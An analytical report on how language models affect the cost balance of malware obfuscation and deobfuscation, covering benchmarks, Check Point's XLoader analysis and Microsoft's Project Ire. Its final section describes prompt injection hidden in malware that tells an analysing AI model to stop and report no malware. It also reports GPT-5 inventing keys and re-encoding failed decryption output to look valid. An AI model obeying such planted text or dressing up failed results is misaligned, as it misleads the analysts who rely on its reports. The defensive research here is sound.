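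Some critics think the concept is too vague to measure. According to a Cato Institute essay, the academic literature became confused about how to measure the balance and what its central variables were. Lohn partly agrees in the longer paper, noting that "balance" can refer to the likelihood of conflict, money spent, damage done, power to coerce or inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. Published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn proposes asking how AI shifts the advantage instead of who has it.

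Judging whether attackers or defenders are winning requires data on trends. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, says he has only a "qualitative hand-wavy answer" to who is winning on the internet, but he welcomes an attempt by Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, to assemble better evidence. They sort indicators into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Defenders appear to be getting better at their work, but the harm is growing. By one security company's count, the time intruders spend inside a network before defenders detect and eject them fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. But in a different dataset, the median loss per incident is about 15 times its 2008 level.

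The critics have a strong case against any single verdict on whether cyberspace favours attackers or defenders, but their case is weaker for a narrow question about obfuscation, where people can count the resources involved.

### Five quantities that matter

The first is the attacker's cost per working variant, meaning a version of the malware that runs properly and gets past the automatic defences it meets. Failed attempts count towards this cost. If disguising a program costs $1 but behavioural detection stops 19 in 20 versions, each working variant costs $20. Cheaper obfuscation will make little difference if most of the attacker's money goes on something else, such as changing what the malware does.

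The other side of the comparison is the defender's burden per analysed sample, which includes the computing bill, the time a person spends checking the answer, and the harm from mistakes. A sample doesn't count as analysed if the model produces a plausible but wrong server address, even if the model was cheap to run.

The value of an analysis depends partly on how many malware variants it covers. A file hash covers only one, while a rule that describes a feature shared by a whole malware family may cover thousands.

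Who benefits also depends on how many potential victims one detection rule protects. A rule for mass-mailed malware can protect every customer of an antivirus company. If the attacker builds a separate variant for each target, or if the campaign ends before customers receive the rule, the work of analysing the malware may protect nobody, though it could still help with the clean-up.

Finally, the balance depends on how much defenders need to read code to detect malware, since sandboxes and EDR software can detect some malware without reading its code. The less defenders rely on reading code, the less either side gains from a change in how much effort obfuscation takes.

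Four of these quantities fit into a simple formula. Let *a* be the attacker's cost per working variant, *d* the defender's cost per analysis, *k* the number of variants each analysis covers, and *r* the share of working variants that defenders have to read. Then

defender's cost per attacker dollar = (r × d) / (k × a)

A higher result favours attackers. The calculation excludes the number of victims protected because it is a benefit of defence, and Slayton counts benefits separately from costs.

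### How cheaper attacks can still favour defenders

The following example uses invented numbers. For simplicity, defenders have to read every variant and each analysis covers only one, so *r* and *k* are both 1.

| Invented figures | Before language models | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost per variant | $10 | $1 |
| Defender's cost per analysis | $800 | $5 |
| Defender's cost per attacker dollar | $80 | $5 |

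An attacker with $1,000 could once make 100 variants, and analysing them all would have cost $80,000. The same $1,000 now pays for 1,000 variants, but analysing them costs only $5,000. Making a variant has become ten times cheaper and analysing one 160 times cheaper, so the cost of analysis relative to attack has fallen by a factor of 16, which favours defenders. Reporting only that AI had cut the price of a malware variant by 90% would wrongly suggest that attackers had gained.

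A better balance for defenders doesn't guarantee less harm, because lower prices may attract new criminals or lead existing ones to do more. If attackers' total spending on variants rises from $1,000 to $16,000, defenders again pay $80,000, and they face 16,000 variants instead of 100. Some of the new variants will do damage before anyone analyses them.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

The example assumes that the model always works. If it instead failed on every new variant, the defender would pay $5 for the failed attempt and $800 for a human analyst. That is $805 for each dollar the attacker spends, about ten times as much as before language models.

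Far fewer failures than that would eliminate the gain. If a share *p* of variants defeats the model, the average analysis costs 5 + 800*p* dollars, which exceeds the original $80 once *p* is above about 9.4%. With a model that succeeds on nine samples out of ten, the defender would pay $85 per attacker dollar, slightly more than at the start. An average success rate can be misleading because human labour is so expensive in this example that the rare failures account for most of the cost.

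This calculation assumes a variant that defeats the model costs the attacker no more than any other. The price of such a variant matters as much as whether one exists. If each costs $20, the defender pays only about $40 per attacker dollar, half the original figure, even when every variant defeats the model.

The cost of unnoticed failures is harder to estimate. If a person has to check every answer, at $75 a sample, the total comes to $80 and the gain disappears. Skipping the checks saves money but lets some wrong rules through.

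The result can also reverse without the model failing. Suppose that before language models, one $800 analysis covered 100 similar variants that cost attackers $10 each, so the defender spent 80 cents per attacker dollar. If attackers can now make every variant so different that each needs its own analysis, the defender spends $5 per attacker dollar. The prices are the same as in the table, but the balance has moved towards attackers by a factor of about six. To get back to 80 cents, each $5 analysis would have to cover at least seven variants.

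The less defenders rely on reading code, the less money is at stake. If a sandbox gives them what they need for 95% of variants, the original figures of $80 and $5 fall to $4 and 25 cents, though defenders still gain by a factor of 16.

These quantities will also change as each side adapts. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI spending on attack and defence, attackers' AI raises the chance of a breach whatever the defender does, and it also makes existing defences less effective. The second effect grows with the defender's investment, because there is more defence to erode, so spending on AI defence increases the attacker's incentive to spend on AI too. Each extra unit of attacker AI erodes less than the one before, which slows this escalation somewhat. For obfuscation, this suggests that the share of variants that defeat an AI model could rise as more defenders depend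 on it. A low failure rate measured before attackers had reason to target the model would then understate later failures.

### Evidence that would show a shift

Healey and Jain start by asking what defenders would expect to see if they were gaining the advantage. For obfuscation, the full cost of a correct analysis should fall faster than the cost of producing a working variant, on malware the model hasn't encountered before. New detection rules should arrive sooner and reach more people before the campaign ends. Attackers might change their obfuscation more often, pay more for obfuscation that works, or turn to other ways of avoiding detection.

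If attackers were gaining, more samples would need a human analyst, each detection rule would catch fewer variants, and the backlog of unanalysed malware would grow. Campaigns would also infect more computers before the first useful rule appeared. These changes would be stronger evidence if they occurred even at security companies with good models and skilled staff, since a hospital's losses might reflect missing updates.

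A rise in the number of obfuscated samples wouldn't show which side obfuscation favours. Attackers may be using more of it because it works, or because defenders keep breaking it and attackers have to obfuscate their malware again. Healey and Jain describe the same difficulty with zero-days. Google observed 97 in use in 2023, over 50% more than the year before, which could mean that attackers were getting stronger or that faster patching had made older flaws less useful to them.

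Experiments can separate these explanations if they measure both sides and let each respond to the other. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) takes this approach to software flaws. Attackers submit exploits and defenders submit repairs. The study then tests whether further attacks defeat the repairs, because a repair that stops the original exploit may fail against the next one. An equivalent test for obfuscation would let the malware's author revise the obfuscation after a model had analysed it, then record the resources used for the revision and for the next analysis, and whether the existing detection rule still worked.

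## How well do language models undo obfuscation?

In 2024, Patsakis and colleagues gave several language models short scripts from the Emotet campaign and asked for the download addresses hidden in them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026) reports that these models could not remove every layer of obfuscation, but they uncovered hidden strings and simplified the code enough to help a human analyst.

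That was one criminal operation, and the models are now more than two years old. Researchers have since tested many other kinds of obfuscation. They usually obfuscate a program on their own so they can compare the model's answer with the original. Their results range from almost complete success to complete failure, partly because they define success differently.

### What the scores measure

A model given the flattened version of `sum_to`, the function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, might restore the original except for writing `i < n` instead of `i <= n`. The text would be almost identical to the original and just as simple, but running it on 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give 0, 1, 3 and 6 instead of 1, 3, 6 and 10. Another model might return only the formula `n * (n + 1) / 2`, which gives the right answers but shares almost no text with the original.

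Text similarity is the easiest thing to measure. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts how many short runs of symbols the model's answer shares with the original program. CodeBLEU also compares the structure of the code and how data moves through it. Both would probably rank the faulty `sum_to` above the correct formula.

Simplicity scores mostly rely on Halstead's measures, which count a program's operators (such as a plus sign) and operands (such as a variable or a number). Chen, Jin and Lin (2025), in *JsDeObsBench*, calculate

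simplification = 1 − (Halstead length after deobfuscation / Halstead length before)

so code that shrinks from 200 symbols to 50 scores 0.75. A model that deleted nearly everything would score close to 1, which is why the number means little until someone has checked that the code still works.

The best way to check that deobfuscated code still behaves correctly is to run it. Chen and colleagues feed test inputs to the deobfuscated program and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Malware comes without test inputs, so they run the obfuscated and deobfuscated versions in an instrumented environment, record actions such as requesting a web address or writing a file, and compare the records. But a tool that returned its input unchanged would pass both tests, so a high score for behaviour is evidence of good deobfuscation only if the code also became simpler.

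For a defender who wants indicators of compromise, the most direct measure is whether the model found the right server address. A model can do that without producing any readable code, and it can get one digit of the address wrong in code that is otherwise excellent.

### JavaScript

Chen and colleagues started from 1,298 working JavaScript programs, all solutions to programming exercises, and disguised them with a popular free obfuscator. Seven transformations, alone and in combination, gave them 36,260 obfuscated programs. They prepared another 4,515 from real malware. They then tested six models from 2023 and 2024, the strongest being the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and two conventional deobfuscators that apply fixed rules, Synchrony and JS-deobfuscator. (The paper's "Mixtral" is the smaller Mistral 7B.)

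| | Behaviour preserved, ordinary programs | Behaviour preserved, malware | Simplification, malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 7.7% | 0.52 |
| Codestral | 84.2% | 22.2% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 64.3% | 25.0% | 0.29 |
| CodeLlama | 60.1% | 22.3% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.7% | 9.0% | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.0% | 3.1% | 0.64 |
| Synchrony | 83.5% | 86.2% | 0.17 |
| JS-deobfuscator | 84.0% | 84.1% | 0.08 |

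On ordinary programs, GPT-4o preserved behaviour more often than either conventional tool, but its lead depends on a single transformation, "self-defending", which makes code stop working if someone reformats it. The conventional tools preserved behaviour in only 2 of 1,298 such programs, but in an average of about 98% on the other six transformations. They were also roughly 20 times faster than the models.

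The conventional tools often failed to make the code easier to read. On average, JS-deobfuscator shortened ordinary programs by about 2%, and GPT-4o shortened them by 38%. In one example, Codestral turned code full of meaningless names into a clear function that adds up the digits of a number, while Synchrony returned the code almost unchanged.

The models did much worse on malware, some of which was already obfuscated before the researchers added their own layers. None preserved behaviour in more than about a quarter of cases. GPT-4o did so in 7.7%, which partly reflects OpenAI's policy, because the model refused many of the requests, apparently when the code or the task triggered its safety rules. But most of the valid code it did return also behaved differently from the original. Mistral 7B had the highest simplification score but preserved behaviour only 3% of the time, so most of that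 score came from code that no longer did what the malware did.

Some of the errors would be hard to notice. One program joined three pieces of text in the order third, first, second. A model returned clean code that ran without an error message but joined them in the order second, first, third. If those pieces had formed a server address, an analyst would have blocked the wrong server.

Survival depended heavily on the type of transformation. Averaged over the six models, 79% of programs survived when the obfuscator had only removed spaces and line breaks, compared with 47% when it had hidden the text strings. This is a problem for defenders, who are often looking for those strings.

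Combined transformations were harder still to undo. With six at once, GPT-4o preserved behaviour in about 20% of cases and the other models in about 2%. The conventional tools' scores fell too, by more than 80 percentage points between one transformation and seven. Real obfuscated scripts usually combine several transformations, so the results for single ones overstate how well both kinds of tool would work in practice.

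### Training a model for the task

The models in that test had no special training in deobfuscation. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Code Deobfuscation* (2025), a study listed by the German research centre CISPA, examined what such training adds. The researchers disguised C functions with Tigress, a widely used academic obfuscator, and fine-tuned two models by training them further on examples of the task. In the hardest scenario, the better model shortened programs by 89% on average. Both models could handle up to seven transformations applied in sequence, and they consistently did better than general-purpose models and a compiler's automatic clean-up.

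The 89% is a Halstead length, so it doesn't show how many of the shorter programs were correct. In its own summary of the work, BINSEC names incorrect code as the main difficulty, though it expects larger models to produce less of it. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the models were reproducing functions they had memorised. The study came out in July 2025, so it doesn't cover newer models.

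Training doesn't always help. In *Stage-Supervised Latent Reasoning for Single-Shot JavaScript Deobfuscation*, Feng and Saha (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a very small model from 2024 with 3 billion parameters. They trained one version only on pairs of obfuscated and clean programs, and the other also on the intermediate steps a conventional tool takes to deobfuscate them. Out of 20 test programs, the original model got 2 right, the version trained on pairs got none, and the version trained on steps got 8. Twenty small programs can't establish much, and results from a model this small don't show how well the best models perform. But the results suggest that a model can learn to produce text that looks deobfuscated without learning how to deobfuscate.

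Another approach is to give the model the output of an exact program analysis tool. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) fine-tuned three models on C programs together with the output of KLEE, a symbolic execution tool. The models preserved the programs' behaviour better with KLEE's output than without it.

Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Obfuscated to Obvious*, leave even less to the model. Their tool, JSimplifier, deobfuscates JavaScript with conventional static and dynamic analysis, then uses a language model only to suggest better names for the variables and functions. This fits what Chen and colleagues found, since rule-based tools do worst at names and a badly chosen name can't break the program. Zhou and colleagues also collected 44,421 real-world obfuscated scripts, 23,212 of them malicious, which gives later researchers something closer to an analyst's daily work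 than obfuscated programming exercises.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, a 2026 case study on Claude Opus 4.6, reports that false names planted in code can survive the model's clean-up. The result may otherwise look readable, but those names can still mislead the person reading it.

### Compiled programs

Most Windows malware reaches the analyst as machine code. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025) tested eight commercial models on the machine instructions of one short function with four branches, both plain and under three transformations from a free tool called OLLVM. The models included the best available in March 2025, such as GPT-4.5, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and a few older or smaller ones, such as GPT-4o. The researchers rated each attempt by how much human help it needed, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (so wrong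 that the analyst would have to start again).

Control-flow flattening was the easiest to undo. GPT-4.5, o1 and Grok 3 did it with no help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed little or none. The paper's abstract ranks bogus branches as easier, but only Claude removed them unaided. Instruction substitution replaces a simple calculation with a longer equivalent. Claude needed modest hints to undo it, and the other models either needed an expert to rework the answer or produced nothing useful.

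With all three transformations together, every model failed. Five gave answers at level 5 and three gave no meaningful answer.

The bogus branches relied on an opaque predicate like the one in `sum_to`. GPT-4o treated the condition as if it could fail and included the dead branch in its answer. DeepSeek-R1, given the combined version, inserted numbers that appeared nowhere in the program, such as 0xDEADBEEF, a common programming placeholder. In real malware, a constant like that might be part of a decryption key.

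The test covered a single function, and the ratings involve judgement. The authors work for Promon, which sells software protection and has a commercial interest in obfuscation that AI can't undo. The French security company Quarkslab had earlier broken the same combination with symbolic execution, although this took considerable manual work and expertise. So the models of March 2025 failed on obfuscation that other methods could undo. Promon's *App Threat Report Q1 2026* (2026) tested ten models, again comparing simple with complex obfuscation.

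### The largest benchmark

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested compiled code on a far larger scale. Its BinDeobfBench collection contains 2,108,736 obfuscated programs, made from 2,092 C and C++ programs, each obfuscated with all 63 possible combinations of six transformations and compiled in 16 ways. The models were tested on a sample of these, given as pseudocode from a decompiler.

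The benchmark appeared in April 2026, but the models it tested were already old. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, o1 from December 2024, and the newest general model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, from May 2025. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers also tested two small specialised models. ReCopilot had been trained on many kinds of program analysis, but not on deobfuscation. For the other, the researchers rebuilt ChatDEOB, a published method for fine-tuning on deobfuscation, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

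Pseudocode generally won't run, so nobody could test its behaviour directly. The "semantic preservation" score instead compares it with the original in two ways. A small language model rates how similar their meanings seem (55% of the score), and a program counts how many inputs, global variables, function calls and return values the two versions share (45%).

This score is not a success rate. An obfuscated program behaves exactly like its original, so a true test of behaviour would give it 100% before any model had changed it. In the first column, it scores between 61% and 86%.

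| Single transformation | Untouched | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatDEOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus branches | 71.0% | 68.1% | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| Instruction substitution | 86.2% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| Flattening | 68.2% | 78.2% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 73.7% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| Opaque predicates | 70.0% | 66.6% | 63.1% | 80.1% |
| Split-up assignments | 60.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% | 85.0% |

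Compared with leaving the code obfuscated, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 improved the score on two of the six transformations and lowered it on the other four. ChatDEOB improved it on five, but the researchers had trained it on the same transformations and on other programs from the same collection. Malware obfuscated with an unfamiliar tool would be a harder test.

The paper concludes that reasoning ability matters more than model size. The table supports this only weakly, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each did better than the other on three of the six transformations. The evidence is stronger for heavy obfuscation. The specialist models ChatDEOB and ReCopilot averaged 78.24% and 74.18% with one transformation, but each dropped about 20 points, to 58.30% and 54.62%, with all six at once. DeepSeek-R1 led on that test with 62.89%.

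A semantic score of 62.89% doesn't mean that 63% of the programs were deobfuscated correctly. DeepSeek-R1's output at the heaviest level of obfuscation also took nearly five times as much effort to read as ordinary unobfuscated code, by a Halstead estimate.

Rule-based tools worked well on the obfuscation they could handle. D810, a plug-in for the decompiler IDA, restored flattened code to 83% text similarity with the original, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-R1. But the rule-based tools couldn't process the combined transformations at all, so the models can't be compared with them at the heavier levels of obfuscation.

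The researchers also compiled and obfuscated 500 functions from published malware source code. DeepSeek-R1 cut the estimated reading effort by about 60% but had trouble preserving the meaning of disguised arithmetic. ChatDEOB preserved the most meaning. The malware was real, but the researchers still did the obfuscating themselves, rather than a criminal who wanted to defeat them.

More readable code doesn't necessarily help an analyst. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of people reverse engineering software with and without a language model, found almost no change in experts' performance. The names and other details that the models recovered were unhelpful more often than not. The study covers practice in 2024 and 2025 and isn't specific to obfuscated code, but it is a reason not to assume that a better Halstead score saves analysts time.

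### Finding the hidden address

Morales and colleagues asked models to find the indicator itself rather than produce readable code. They hid an IP address (the numerical address of a computer on a network) in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs and made 12 disguised versions of every program. They asked five commercial models of the 2024 generation (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Command-R7B) whether the code contained an address and, if so, which one.

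Four of the five models detected the address in every program when the researchers encoded it in Base64, renamed the variables, inserted dead code or restructured the whole program with an obfuscator. Command-R7B, the smallest model, handled the lighter obfuscation but failed on the restructured code.

When the researchers encrypted the address, success fell almost to zero for all five models, whether the encryption used AES-256, a modern standard, or XOR, a simple operation that offers almost no protection when the key is known. The key was known here, because each program contained it along with the routine that decrypts the address. Adding further obfuscation changed little. The paper's discussion mentions an exception for Grok-2, but the paper's own totals rule this out, since Grok-2 found an address in only 35% of all queries and the unencrypted versions make up 38%.

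Morales and colleagues infer that language models match patterns and can't reason through a decryption. This experiment may not support so strong a conclusion, because the models had to answer immediately in a short fixed format, without running code or writing out intermediate steps. A human analyst would also fail under those rules. A model with access to a programming environment could let the malware decrypt its own data, as analysts do.

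Wrong answers were rare, with Gemini 1.5 Pro inventing an address in 4.8% of its queries. But they were not random, since one invented address came up 206 times across all the models. That address belongs to a range reserved for private networks, so blocking it would not stop any criminal server and might cut off a device on the defender's own network, such as a printer.

### Judging code without restoring it

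*Digital Camouflage* (2025) tested whether models could classify obfuscated code, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that they can't deobfuscate malware. The researchers disguised 40 C functions with compiler-based obfuscation and asked GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) to classify them. The models often misclassified the functions once they were obfuscated.

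A model can mislabel an obfuscated function and still be able to clean up the code if asked, or guess the right label without understanding the obfuscation. Half the functions contained security flaws and half didn't, but none were malware. The study therefore mainly shows that obfuscation makes flaws harder for these models to spot, although it is presented as research on malware detection.

### What changed in 2026

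None of the tests so far includes a model from the second half of 2026. Most evaluated a single answer from a model without tools, though more recent tests use agents.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, one of the most demanding benchmarks. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging 16,900 lines each, and kept them private so that no model could have seen the source code in training. They added 44 home-made protections against analysis, compiled the programs into 262 versions and set 1,572 tasks that a computer can mark. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), a leaderboard for what appears to be the same benchmark, lists malware as one of its five kinds of program. More than half of the protections have no public implementation, so a model can't simply recognise them.

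In August 2026 the best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored an average of 61.4% per program and fully solved 31.5% of the programs. Zhang called reverse engineering "largely unsolved". Compiler optimisation, which makes the task harder for people, made relatively little difference to the agents.

That assessment was out of date within two months. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which fully solved 88.0% of the programs in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI's one-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 55.9%, compared with 31.5% in the original paper, so the agents probably had different tools or budgets in the two tests. It is fairer to compare OpenAI's own figures, in which the one-attempt failure rate fell from 44.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 12.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

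So the 2025 failures on combined obfuscation no longer show the limit of what models can do. SRE-Bench measures reverse engineering as a whole, and an agent can answer questions about a protected program without restoring clean source code. Those answers are usually enough for a defender. The results don't show that GPT-6 Astra can undo any obfuscation, because nobody revised these protections after seeing how the model got through them.

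The gap between 88.0% and 99.2% also matters in practice. A benchmark automatically checks which of the four attempts was right, but an analyst with four different accounts of new malware has to check them without a known answer. Models have recently given confident wrong answers. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reports that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three other models, working alone, failed to identify a sample called fast16 and at best settled on a plausible but wrong explanation.

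Tests focused on obfuscation broadly agree with SRE-Bench. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes a customer who watched a language model recover the hidden strings from a protected library and announced in early 2026 that such models had made obfuscation obsolete. The company spent a couple of weeks testing whether agents could find strings in increasingly hardened programs, and judged the customer "not right, but not entirely wrong either". Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that by November the security company Intezer had used AI to rebuild source code for a backdoor linked to the Turla hacking group.

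Obfuscation can still make analysis by language models slower and more expensive. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* found this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on code heavily obfuscated with Tigress. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026) reports that a protection layer designed to confuse AI agents slowed them but did not stop them.

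## What happens when analysts use language models on live malware?

Analysts working on live malware have no known correct answers to check their results against, as they would in a benchmark, and the malware's developers keep releasing new versions. Two accounts from 2025 describe the use of AI on live malware in unusual detail. The security company Check Point used a language model to reverse-engineer one very difficult program, and Microsoft ran an AI agent over thousands of files.

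### One difficult program

XLoader steals information and installs other malware. It appeared in 2020 as a rebranding of FormBook, and its developers have made it steadily harder to analyse. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes Check Point's work on the then newly released version 8.0.

The usual method of letting malware decrypt itself works badly on XLoader. It decrypts each important function just before using it and encrypts it again shortly afterwards, so a memory snapshot contains both readable and encrypted code. XLoader may also hide its malicious behaviour if it detects a sandbox, and it mixes the addresses of its real servers with dozens of decoys. An analyst therefore has to read the code, and do so again for each major version.

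The researchers exported what the analysis tool IDA had extracted from the program and uploaded it to ChatGPT, where GPT-5 could analyze it by writing and running its own scripts. When the analysis required a value that existed only while the malware was running, they connected GPT-5 to a debugger.

| Task | Recorded time | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack the program | 39 minutes | Adapt the script to other versions |
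| Decrypt the protected functions | Not measured | Divide up the task, supply a clue and correct the scripts |
| Identify disguised calls to Windows | 55 minutes | Test two scripts and report errors, five rounds each |
| Decrypt 175 text strings | 20 minutes | Very little |
| Decrypt server addresses | 48 minutes | Find two missing pieces of key material |

The four timed tasks took about 2 hours and 42 minutes in total. Bukhteyev concludes that work which once took days now takes hours. That is plausible, but Check Point didn't time an analyst working on version 8.0 without the model. The total also excludes decrypting the protected functions, which Bukhteyev calls the most complex and time-consuming stage for both the researchers and the model.

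On that stage, GPT-5 correctly reimplemented the malware's modified encryption and found most of what it needed to build the keys. But XLoader's developers had scattered one part of the keys so irregularly that the model couldn't write a general rule for finding it, so the researchers wrote one themselves. The team could then decrypt 77 of the 90 functions the model had identified. Other functions used different encryption schemes, and GPT-5 found them only after a researcher pointed out that they didn't begin the way normal functions do. The team decrypted 101 functions in total. Check Point has not published its method of deriving the keys because XLoader's developers could read it too.

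GPT-5 also made mistakes that could have misled a less careful team. It sometimes produced keys that weren't in the data. When a faulty key turned one string into gibberish, the model re-encoded the gibberish to look like proper text. The researchers then required it to cite the exact place in the program that supported each number, and banned it from tidying up output that had failed a check.

These rules worked well partly because decryption is easy to check. A wrong key gives noise instead of working code with recognisable markers at each end, so GPT-5 could test many of its own answers.

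Newer models are much better at reverse engineering, and one of them might find the missing pieces without help. But XLoader's developers have also had another year to change it, and Bukhteyev expected malware developers to adapt to AI analysis. In a November 2026 interview, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, who runs threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, said that obfuscation toolkits and malware developers' own techniques can still make analysis very challenging. Her team still has a person review every conclusion before release, which adds work to each analysis however fast the model is.

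That cost is easy to justify for a program as widespread as XLoader. Analysts also get the server addresses in hours instead of days, so more of the servers are likely to still be in use when the blocks take effect.

### Thousands of files

Few files are worth this much attention. VirusTotal once received 680,000 new samples a day. If each took 2 hours and 42 minutes, about 76,000 sessions would have to run around the clock, with researchers ready to supply the missing keys. A system for incoming files has to work mostly without human help, and its value depends on how often it is wrong across the whole collection.

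Project Ire, which Microsoft described in August 2025, is an agent that reverse engineers a file with decompilers, sandboxes and other tools, then classifies it as malicious or benign. It records the evidence for each step, and a separate tool checks the claims in its final report against that record. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports the system's precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that it flags) on two sets of files.

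| Test set | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The drivers (programs that let Windows control hardware) came from public collections of known good and bad examples, so the underlying models may have been trained on some of them. The hard files are a better test because they were newer than the models' training data, none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify them, and they were waiting for expert review.

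Microsoft's percentages imply that a little over half of the hard files were malicious. Out of 4,000 such files, Project Ire would correctly flag about 580, wrongly flag about 70 and miss more than 1,600 pieces of malware. Its flags are useful because nearly nine in ten flagged files are malicious and an expert can start from the agent's report. The lack of a flag is very weak evidence that a file is safe, because it lowers the chance that the file is malicious only from roughly 55% to about 49%.

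The agent's alarms would also be less reliable on ordinary incoming files, because most of them are harmless. Suppose that 1% of a million files are malicious and that Project Ire does as well as it did on the drivers. It would catch 8,300 of the 10,000 malicious files but also flag 19,800 harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. The 1% is invented, but the problem arises whenever malware is rare. An agent like this is more useful after cheaper tools have dealt with the easy cases, which is how Microsoft used it in the harder test.

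Checking is harder here than with XLoader. Microsoft points out that malware classification has no automatic test of whether an answer is right. In one sample, Project Ire mistook a function for a defence against debugging, and its checking tool marked the claim as unsupported.

Human experts aren't an infallible standard either. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that the agent had contradicted a human expert several times and turned out to be right. Project Ire was also the first analyst at Microsoft, human or machine, to make a strong enough case to justify automatically blocking one sample from an advanced hacking group.

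The minutes Bukhteyev reported and Microsoft's error rates can't simply be combined into a time per correct analysis, because Check Point's experts guided the model through one program, while Project Ire worked alone. Project Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware in its harder test. The evidence that language models help defenders is strong when an expert guides the model through an important sample, but weaker for the large number of files that arrive each day.

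### Text addressed to the analysing model

Malware authors have noticed that defenders use language models. A model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together as text. In an attack called prompt injection, the malware author puts a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt to mislead AI models used to analyse malware. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal that its author had apparently named Skynet. It had conventional protection, including encrypted strings, opaque predicates and checks for sandboxes. It also contained a passage meant to make an AI model abandon its task and report that it had found no malware.

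The passage failed when Check Point tried it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models carried on with the analysis. The program seemed half-finished and may have been an experiment, since it collected private files and then only printed them on the screen. The failure of one clumsy passage on two models doesn't show that the approach is hopeless. Check Point expected better attempts to follow, because the invention of sandboxes had led to hundreds of ways of evading them.

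More attempts followed. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports on 84 samples that Cisco's research group Talos collected from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman traces the technique to FRUITSHELL, a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a two-line comment presenting the script as a harmless calculation.

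Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL, so people had copied the comment without the rest of the malware. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, because adding a comment takes seconds and a criminal whose malware evades detection may never learn whether the comment helped.

Talos's tests are more informative. The most effective techniques steered the model's analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Misleading the model does not guarantee an infection, because the malware may still trigger a signature, a sandbox alarm or EDR software.

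Even so, 35% is a high failure rate for a defence that the attacker can try to defeat with almost no effort. A company that relied on one answer from one model would be taking a serious risk. Asking three times would help a lot if the errors were independent, since all three answers would be wrong in only about 4% of cases (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). But the same text is likely to mislead the same model repeatedly, so a different model or a conventional tool would give a better second opinion.

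The 84 samples are weak evidence of how common the technique is. Talos found them with CAIRN, a toolkit that *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents as a way to hunt for malware that uses or targets AI. The toolkit searches for this kind of language, so it could miss wording that its filters don't recognise. Still, 84 samples in 19 months is tiny compared with the number VirusTotal receives in a day.

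### Does the text have to be detectable?

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this technique because the text must always be readable. A malware author can encrypt code and let the computer decrypt it later, but text can't influence a model that can't read it.

This argument is good but limited. Few ordinary programs contain messages telling an AI system what verdict to reach, so such a message has very poor stealth in Collberg's sense. Looking for it also takes much less effort than reverse engineering.

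But the text only has to be readable when it reaches the model. It may be unreadable in the original file, because modern agents unpack programs, decode strings and read the output of the tools they run. A defender therefore has to check everything that enters the model's input, not just the original file.

Readable text can also be hard to recognise. A search for FRUITSHELL's comment finds exact copies, but a malware author can word the same request in many other ways. A filter that looks for the meaning instead will probably also use a language model, which will itself need protection from the text it processes.

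Some files contain instructions to AI models for legitimate reasons. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) reported on 35,878 "skills", packages that give AI agents new abilities. A skill normally includes directions for the agent, so a filter that treated every instruction to a model as suspicious would flag harmless skills too.

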